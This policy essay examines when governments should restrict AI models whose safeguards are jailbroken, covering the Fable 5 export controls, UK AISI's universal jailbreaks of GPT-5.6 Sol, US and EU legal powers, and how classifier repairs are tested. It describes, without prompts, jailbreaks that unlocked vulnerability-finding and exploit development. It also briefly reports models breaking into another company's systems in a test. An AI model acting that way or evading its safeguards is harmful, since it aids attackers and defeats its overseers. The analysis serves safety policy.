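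The level above High is "Critical". Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that outside experts believe two OpenAI models may have reached a level at which the company's policy calls for a temporary pause in development. The experts said this after the models broke into another company's systems during a test. The pause rule depends on what a model can do and applies to its development, so it wouldn't cover when to restrict a released model because someone had broken its safeguards.

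In June, Anthropic said it wanted Fable 5's safeguards to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to find, and that it relied on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. It argued that this made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This suggests that withdrawal could be justified if a jailbreak gave attackers much more help than those other models do, because the risks would no longer be comparable. But Anthropic didn't say it would withdraw the model in that case. It said only that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to a recall.

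*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious misuse or, if it is, that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. A universal jailbreak of a capable model would leave the developer with neither argument until it repaired the safeguards. By that logic, Google should restrict the model in the meantime, but this is an implication of a research paper, not a promise by the company.

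For officials, the lack of a clear trigger for restricting access matters as much as a weak trigger would. In June, there was no commitment that officials could hold Anthropic to, or that Anthropic could cite when it argued that the Amazon finding did not justify restricting access.

### Four positions on how much is too much

#### No jailbreak is tolerable

Officials reportedly wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No leading model could stay on the market under that standard.

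Blocking nearly everything is hardly a practical way for a developer to meet the standard in cybersecurity. Zvi points out in *GPT-5.6* that a model either can write secure code or can't, so a developer that blocked all help with security flaws would be left with a poor coding tool.

If every safeguard eventually fails, a company should ask before release whether the world could tolerate the model without safeguards. If a single jailbreak could kill thousands of people, even a very good safeguard may not be good enough. That is a reason to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public from the start, or to train a model without them, but it doesn't justify releasing the model and then withdrawing it after the first predictable jailbreak.

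#### Any jailbreak that yields cyberweapon help is serious

David Sacks's version is narrower and covers only jailbreaks that help someone operate a cyberweapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. They report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram is said to be training members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Attackers like these need only a jailbreak that works for their specific task, such as producing ransomware, rather than a universal one.

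It is hard to decide what counts as cyberweapon help. A loose definition would include the help Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers, along with the help any model good at fixing code gives. There is no public evidence that Amazon got help that meets a strict definition, such as the model writing complete exploit chains without supervision.

Sacks's principle is a good reason to investigate immediately. A report of a cyber jailbreak deserves an expert's attention the same day, which some developers don't provide. But the subject of a model's answer doesn't determine how much it helps an attacker, so it can't determine how the developer should respond.

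#### A narrow jailbreak is no cause for recall

Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like Amazon's would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That follows if officials would recall a model over any narrow jailbreak, because Anthropic says every safeguard in use is vulnerable to such jailbreaks, but not if they would act only on those with severe results.

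A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a few behaviours, but one of them could still be terrible, a possibility that Anthropic's own draft severity scale allows for. The company's June statement would have been stronger if it had left out the jailbreak's narrowness and argued only that the output was harmless and available elsewhere. That argument is about how much capability the jailbreak adds, which is what matters for a recall.

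In practice, Anthropic will usually be right. Narrow jailbreaks are common, and most are easier to patch than a universal one, so withdrawing access will rarely be the least disruptive way to stop the harm.

#### The response should follow a rating

CNAS wants the government to rate each jailbreak and choose a response that matches the rating. The mildest response would be a patch, followed by broader changes to the safeguards, then identity checks, and finally an end to public access. This is the most sensible of the four positions because it lets officials treat a trivial jailbreak differently from a catastrophic one. If officials published the rating, a company could also predict roughly how they would respond.

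CNAS does not say which ratings should lead to which responses, and a rating alone isn't enough to decide. It mostly measures *r* in the decision rule, and officials also need to know how well a patch would work and how much would be lost by withdrawing access. Suppose two models have jailbreaks with the same rating, but the developer can fix one in a day and has no idea how to fix the other. It would be reasonable to leave the first model online and restrict the second.

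Rating a jailbreak's severity carefully takes days, and officials need a temporary response in the meantime. Close monitoring and wider blocking are the obvious options, since the company can easily reverse both if the jailbreak turns out to be minor. A short withdrawal is easier to defend if early tests suggest that attackers can get something close to the unrestricted model.

### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

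Within weeks of the Fable 5 order, UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding was more serious than the one behind the order, and it tested whether the US government would apply the same standard to another company.

According to OpenAI's system card, dated July 9, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work autonomously through long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

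Some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, but the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search had little effect on performance. When OpenAI turned off blocking, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and the ordinary model solved 83.6%. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

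OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported and worked to fix them before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. The patches for the known techniques therefore probably left the general weakness in place.

#### What OpenAI and the governments did

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26 and delayed the wider launch at the US government's request, but objected to this becoming the long-term default. OpenAI shared the partners' details with the government. The administration then approved a broad launch after more testing and meetings, according to an Axios report cited in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

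The day after the card's date, Kahn (2026) judged in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that the jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as those that led to the Fable 5 controls. OpenAI kept the model on the market. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company expanded access on August 6, replacing an older model in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 and keeping the same safeguards. OpenAI describes the British government's role only as finding the jailbreaks, reporting them and continuing to test.

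| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers, after release | UK AISI, before release |
| What it unlocked | Identifying a number of vulnerabilities and, once, writing an exploit demonstration | Long autonomous tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| How the finders got in | They asked the model to repair code | They built universal jailbreaks with privileged information about the safeguards |
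| Developer's fix | A new classifier, after the government's order | Fixes for the reported jailbreaks, before launch |
| US response | Export controls for 18 days | A limited preview, then reported approval for a broad launch |

#### Whether the difference makes sense

Some of the differences are reasons to treat OpenAI more gently. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and the exact wording of its policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so "within hours" exaggerates how easily they could do the same. By contrast, anyone could have asked Fable 5 to repair some code. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the publicly documented attacks that FAR.AI tried later in July.

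The limited preview also gave officials and OpenAI time to test the model before the public had it. Nobody had to switch anything off, and companies hadn't yet built their work around it. A restriction at that stage causes much less disruption than one imposed three days after a worldwide release.

The underlying models may also differ. An administration official had said that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach the Critical level because it couldn't carry out complete autonomous attacks on well-protected targets in the company's tests. But OpenAI also said Sol was competitive on an exploit-writing test with Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. If that result reflects Sol's real abilities, a universal jailbreak of Sol would give attackers roughly the capabilities that the government had wanted to keep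 from them that spring.

None of these differences supports the stricter principles that officials reportedly applied to Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have launched if no jailbreak were tolerable. If any jailbreak that yields help with cyberweapons justified a shutdown, one that yields exploit development over long autonomous tasks would qualify much more clearly than the Amazon finding. It is unclear whether US officials knew about UK AISI's results when they approved the launch, but the model stayed available after OpenAI published them.

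Anthropic's position doesn't cover this case, because UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak of its models eventually, but it hasn't said whether it would then withdraw the affected model.

CNAS's four axes give a clearer comparison. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were broader than Amazon's technique and reached the deepest level, long autonomous work. They also seem to have unlocked more dangerous help. Fable 5 looked worse only on diffusion, because a simple request is easier to copy than an expert team's jailbreak. But even then, only a few trusted people knew either technique. A consistent official would have restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at least as strictly as Fable 5, unless the fixes and the limited preview had already removed most of the risk.

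That exception is a reasonable defence of the GPT-5.6 launch. Patching the known jailbreaks, blocking more requests and continuing to test may well have been the right response for a model that defenders also need. The same reasoning would have supported leaving Fable 5 online under close monitoring while Anthropic trained its classifier, because on the public evidence its jailbreak gave attackers less than those for GPT-5.6. The June order is consistent with the July approval only if officials had unpublished evidence about Fable 5 or acted mainly out of fear that foreign intelligence services were already trying to get Anthropic's models.

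## The legal powers to withdraw a model and the evidence they require

The rules the Commerce Department used in June did not require it to show Anthropic its evidence. Other powers over AI models have stricter conditions. They differ in who may use them, what officials must find first, how much notice the developer gets and whether a court can review the decision.

### US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian products need a licence to leave the United States. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as goods. BIS usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence from then on.

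According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent letters like the one Anthropic received to stop companies selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. These letters are private, and broader public restrictions often follow. Anthropic's letter, however, applied to every foreign national.

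According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, one covering emerging technology and the other foreign military intelligence.

#### Emerging technology

The first ground is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It has two steps:

1. Several federal agencies together identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States and whether controls would stop it spreading. The public must get a chance to comment.
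2. The Commerce Secretary controls exports of the technologies identified in the first step. The Secretary can do this immediately by telling one company that it needs a licence.

Lutnick clearly took the second step, but it is much less clear that anyone took the first for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Four House members, two from each party, asked him about this in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later said that is-informed letters don't need the interagency process that licence applications go through. That may be true of the letters in general, but section 4817 has its own interagency step. Commerce could argue that some earlier, broader identification of AI was enough. There is little past practice to go by. According to the Miami Herald, citing Reuters, an export control expert said Commerce had never used this power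 before.

Section 4817 also exempts anything covered by section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications from US sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Fable 5 and its answers arguably informational, but treats the protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. Because section 4817 applies that limit to emerging technology, the argument that Fable 5 is informational applies directly to Lutnick's first ground.

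#### Foreign military intelligence

The second ground is a BIS regulation, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries, or support certain military uses there. A company can then apply for a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

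The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable" or set a minimum amount of evidence. Its test doesn't address safeguards directly, so a jailbreak matters only if it makes one of those services more likely to get something useful from the model.

Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He may not have needed to, because the regulation also applies if the product is likely to end up with a military intelligence service, whatever the service does with it. The stronger objection is to the order's breadth. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence, but finds no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person regardless of country.

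Commerce could answer that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account under a false name from a third country. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

#### Whether using a model counts as an export

Both grounds apply only to exports and similar transfers. BIS's *Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second kind is called a "deemed export". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer who works there, the law treats this as an export to France. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, permanent residents and people with certain kinds of protected status are exempt.

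Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. Lawyers have suggested three things that Anthropic might be exporting in that exchange.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the model's weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees rather than ordinary users. Those employees may include some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

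Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 away from its users by controlling access to the model, and the legal basis for that is doubtful. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code behind it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS didn't already have that power.

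Commerce might reply that access can become a transfer through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code with much effort.

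Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Rozenshtein argues that a model's answers could count as technology if they helped someone build controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick didn't name any such answers or tools, and his letter restricted the models themselves.

The evidence about the jailbreak would matter most under the third theory. Commerce would have to show that Fable 5 could give foreigners controlled information despite its safeguards, and a demonstration that produced only harmless or public information would hardly be enough. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce could still defend a blanket ban as a precaution, but it would then have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

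#### What a court can review

People who think a federal agency has acted arbitrarily can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the US Code's *Administrative procedure* (section 4821) exempts export control decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review and on consulting the public about new rules. The law that the 2018 Act replaced had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under the older law as "final and unreviewable".

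A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded those powers (The Next Web, 2026). It also argued that the models were informational materials.

Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful. Even if Legion had won, the judge might have ruled only on what counts as an export, not on whether Amazon's technique was dangerous.

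Anthropic's separate case over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label gives some idea of what happens when judges do examine the evidence. The label restricts the company's government business but not its sales to the public. An appeals court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war.

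In the other court, the government eventually had to hand over the record behind its decision. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judges may defer to the government on national security in an emergency and still find its evidence thin once they read it. Under section 4821, a company challenging an export control may never get a judge to read the government's record.

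#### What Commerce relied on

Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the order was based on Commerce's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global reports that he said such assessments are the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release, according to the Miami Herald. That approval is hard to explain if CAISI had found the risk before Amazon's call. If CAISI assessed the risk after the call, it had about a day to do so. Kessler may have been referring to classified work that would explain the timing, but his answer doesn't show what CAISI tested or found.

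### Voluntary review under the June executive order

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It required agencies to design a voluntary way for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The agencies' deadline was August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

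Under this plan, developers can share a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what models can do, as described in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials can also help a developer choose trusted partners for early access.

The order includes a disclaimer, quoted in MLex's *US President Trump signs AI cybersecurity order with voluntary pre-release vetting* (2026), that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet Lutnick's letter soon required Anthropic to get a licence. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act. Developers therefore couldn't treat the disclaimer as a promise that they wouldn't need a licence.

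When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary path. A company can still refuse a review, but Commerce may respond with export controls.

#### Its status in December 2026

In late July it was still unclear how a review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). In August an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

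By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. The big AI companies had read it, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Some details of the tests may need to stay secret because they could help someone prepare an attack, but that is a poor reason to hide who has to submit a model or what happens when it does badly.

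On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They promised to monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire outside auditors and have a committee of the board review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

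At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The audits could eventually give officials better evidence about safeguards. But neither the accord nor the June executive order lets anyone force a model offline, so an official who wanted to do that would probably use export controls again.

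### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has an express power to have a general-purpose AI model withdrawn. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is following the law. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation of systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, but it has to state its reasons.

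Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on reducing risk. The text requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still find it hard to defend withdrawing a model on weaker evidence than it needs to ask for a patch, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

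The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first, except in urgent cases, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

The Amazon finding would probably not have justified a withdrawal under these rules, at least on the public evidence. The AI Office would have had to show a systemic risk, and a few known flaws that other models could also find are weak evidence of one. A universal jailbreak that unlocked long autonomous attacks would be much stronger evidence. The Commission couldn't have acted in June anyway, because these powers only took effect on August 2, 2026. There is therefore very little precedent for how strictly it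 will interpret them.

US states have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it lets the state seek fines. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Neither law expressly lets officials order a model off the market, though the incident reports could become evidence for someone who has that power.

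### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Governments had cut off an AI system over failed safeguards before June, though only within their own borders. Indonesia blocked xAI's Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Many of them hadn't needed a jailbreak, because Grok produced the images on request.

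Malaysia's communications regulator had sent the company notices earlier that month. It decided that the company's replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse, and said the block on Grok would last until effective safeguards were in place. Malaysia restored access on January 23 after the company added protections. Indonesia restored it on February 1, after the company described its new measures in a letter, but kept the option of blocking Grok again if it found more violations.

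These governments had much simpler evidence to assess than Commerce did. The images were circulating publicly, so officials didn't need an expert to judge whether the model's answers were harmful. They also had little reason to measure capability gain, because each new image hurts the person in it even if other software could have made it. Exploit code, by contrast, does no damage until someone uses it, and it may add nothing if the attacker could have got it elsewhere.

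Waiting for visible harm works reasonably well when each failure does limited harm, although the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came too late for the people already pictured. If a jailbreak could lead to an attack on a power grid, officials would have to act before any harm was visible, on much less certain evidence.

### How the standards of evidence compare

| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Notice to the developer | How to challenge it |
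|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emerging-technology control | Commerce, once several agencies have identified the technology | The technology is essential to national security | A letter can take effect immediately | Mainly by arguing that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution |
| US military-intelligence control | BIS | An "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach certain foreign services or uses | A letter can take effect immediately | The same |
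| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing, except in urgent cases | EU courts |

None of these tests mentions jailbreaks or sets a minimum severity. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), a lobbyist who specialises in AI, describes two ways to fill that gap. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model lets adversaries do more than they already could. Under a capability-based approach, they act if the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

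Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 works only under the first approach. The 2018 Act is closer to this approach, because the agencies must consider what other countries have developed and whether a control would stop the technology spreading. The military-intelligence regulation has no such requirement, so Commerce could rely on it without comparing Fable 5 with any other model.

Hoefer points out that the capability-based approach is easier to administer. An official needs to know only what one model can do, whereas a fair comparison requires up-to-date knowledge of everything else an attacker could use. He worries that agencies will therefore drift towards this broader approach without anyone choosing it. CAISI already has much of the expertise needed for comparisons, but the government has not published a standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

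### Acting fast on secret evidence

Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block a model, but wants that power to come from a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein recounts that days before the June order, Amodei had argued for letting the government stop a model if a third-party assessment found it unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

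This position suits Anthropic, since a slower process would have kept Fable 5 on sale for longer. But critics with no product to sell have made similar complaints. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people should know the rules in advance so that they can follow them. Anthropic could not have known in June which jailbreaks would prevent it from releasing a model without a licence.

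The best argument for acting quickly is that some harms are irreversible. Hoefer, who takes the capability-based view seriously, notes that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread. If a foreign service were about to use a jailbreak to copy a model's abilities or attack a hospital system, a month of hearings would take too long. Officials may also have good reason to keep their evidence secret. If they revealed how they knew that a hostile group had access to Mythos, the group could change its methods and the government might lose its source.

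That argument supports speed and some secrecy, but not every feature of the June order. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and described how to apply for a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He set no test that Anthropic could meet to end the requirement. When he eased the restrictions on June 26, he reserved the right to change them again, according to the letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

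Commerce could have told Anthropic what it had to fix without exposing any intelligence source. Anthropic had already seen the report it believed was behind the order, so keeping that jailbreak secret from the company would have achieved nothing. If officials had other evidence, they could have shown it to people with security clearances. The House members offered Lutnick a classified meeting for this purpose.

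Congress could pass a law that lets Commerce suspend access within hours but ends the suspension after, say, two weeks unless an independent technical reviewer confirms the danger and a judge with access to the classified evidence approves an extension. If CAISI tested reported jailbreaks, as CNAS wants, its results could provide much of that evidence. But CAISI is part of Commerce, so someone outside the department would need to check its work.

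With a deadline, officials might correctly suspect a serious threat but fail to prove it in time, and the model would go back online. They could reduce that risk by asking for short extensions, but each one would need new evidence, or the temporary order would slowly become permanent. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and he may be right that detailed rules would go out of date quickly. A requirement to produce evidence within a fixed period would not, because it doesn't depend on what the latest models can do.

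## Repairing the safeguard and restoring access

Lutnick's letter set no test that Anthropic had to pass to get its models back. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique. Judging the repair requires knowing how Anthropic tested it and how much it hindered honest users.

### How a developer repairs a jailbreak

A developer usually has only a few examples of a new jailbreak. A classifier trained on those alone might learn to block their exact wording and little else, so a good repair takes four steps:

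1. Collect or generate many variants of the reported prompts.
2. Retrain the classifier on them, along with harmless requests that it should allow.
3. Test it on the original technique, on variants left out of the training and on harmless requests.
4. Watch live use for versions that still get through.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tried the first three steps. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, took six known kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each. They used these to retrain a classifier that screened prompts for three models of the time. With only one real example of each kind, the best method cut the jailbreaks' success rate by an average of 99.6%, and by 93.6% for new variants.

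The variants kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that the familiar versions kept. A developer who tests the repair only against the reported technique will overestimate how well it works against someone who adapts that technique.

The best method caused very few extra refusals, but the harmless requests used to test it came from ordinary chats with inappropriate content already filtered out. Those are fairly easy to tell apart from an attack. A programmer's request to fix a security flaw is much harder to tell apart, because an attacker might type the same thing.

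Repairs also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that was trained on one month of labelled examples and became less accurate over the next nine months as attackers changed their methods. Having people label new examples every week would help but is expensive. Because the attacks changed slowly, the detector could instead be retrained on its own classifications, though a sudden new technique might be harder to learn this way.

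### The repair to Fable 5

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's apps automatically send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that software connecting directly to the model gets no automatic fallback by default.

Anthropic hasn't published the number of attempts behind the 99% figure or said how the classifier did on new variants. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 random attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the block rate is at least 99%. CyberScoop reported the rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic's post supports only 99%. The higher rate would mean a tenth as many failures and would take about 3,000 attempts to support.

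CAISI ran the main outside check. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results or its own verdict. Lutnick also cited no test results in his post about approving Fable 5, which is quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

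The reported verdict covers the old safeguards too, so it can't explain why Fable 5 was acceptable on June 30 but not on June 12. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that UK AISI built within hours also casts some doubt on the verdict. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards were strong compared with those on other models, which could well be true.

#### The effect on programmers

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how many more. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored model solved 54.8% of tasks on the first attempt on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June score. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost about half its lead. Its results on other professional work hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier caused the drop.

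One benchmark can't show how often the classifier blocks ordinary users. A long coding task involves many requests, and a single block could spoil it. But the result partly supports Moussouris, who had predicted that Anthropic couldn't fix the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code.

### What a 99% block rate means

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

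1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a block rate of 99.9%, it would be about 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier tends to give the same result for the same words, so resending a blocked prompt rarely helps. In an extreme case, the classifier might always block 99 phrasings out of 100 and always miss the other one. Someone who found the missed phrasing could use it every time and tell others about it. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also do better than 63%.

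A successful attempt may not help an attacker much, either. According to Anthropic, other models readily give the kind of help that Amazon's researchers got. A serious attack would also usually take several useful answers, and at a 1% success rate, an attacker who needed five would have to make 500 attempts on average.

A hundred attempts would produce about 99 blocks, which a developer could easily notice if they were all on one account. If the developer suspended every account at its tenth block, an attacker would have only about a 10% chance of getting an answer first, but an attacker with ten accounts would still have a 63% chance. The rule would also suspend honest users. A programmer would reach ten blocks after about 1,000 requests if the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of them. A developer therefore has to look at what people asked for as well as how often the classifier blocked them.

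### The cost of false positives

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
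| Stricter: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 2% | 99.9 on average | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Narrower: catches 98%, wrongly flags 0.15% | 98 | about 1,500 | 6% |

The standard classifier is better than none if a harmful request does more than about 100 times as much damage as a false positive. The stricter one stops, on average, 0.9 more harmful requests but blocks another 9,999 harmless ones, so it is worth using instead only if a harmful request does at least about 11,000 times as much damage as a false positive.

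Either ratio could be realistic. A programmer whose debugging question goes to Opus 4.8 may lose a few minutes, while ransomware can cost a hospital millions of dollars. But if Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, the repair inconvenienced many programmers for almost no gain in security. It would still have made sense as a way to get the controls lifted, or as a precaution in case the technique also worked on harder flaws.

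### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic had already accepted a very high rate of false positives in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model.

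On August 7, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, and then retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help more people interpret lab results or study biology, but requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

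The 85% figure includes all biology fallbacks, even correct ones. Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss, and said only that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

Retraining can help a classifier distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, reducing false positives without missing more harmful requests. Moving the boundary to reduce false positives would let more harmful requests through. In the table, the narrower classifier has 85% fewer false positives than the standard one, but it misses one more harmful request in every million. That trade could be well worth making if the requests are for minor cyber help, but far too dangerous if they are for help with a biological weapon. Without the miss rates, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made such a trade.

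### Looser rules in September

Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards on the next version of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, anyone may use that model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

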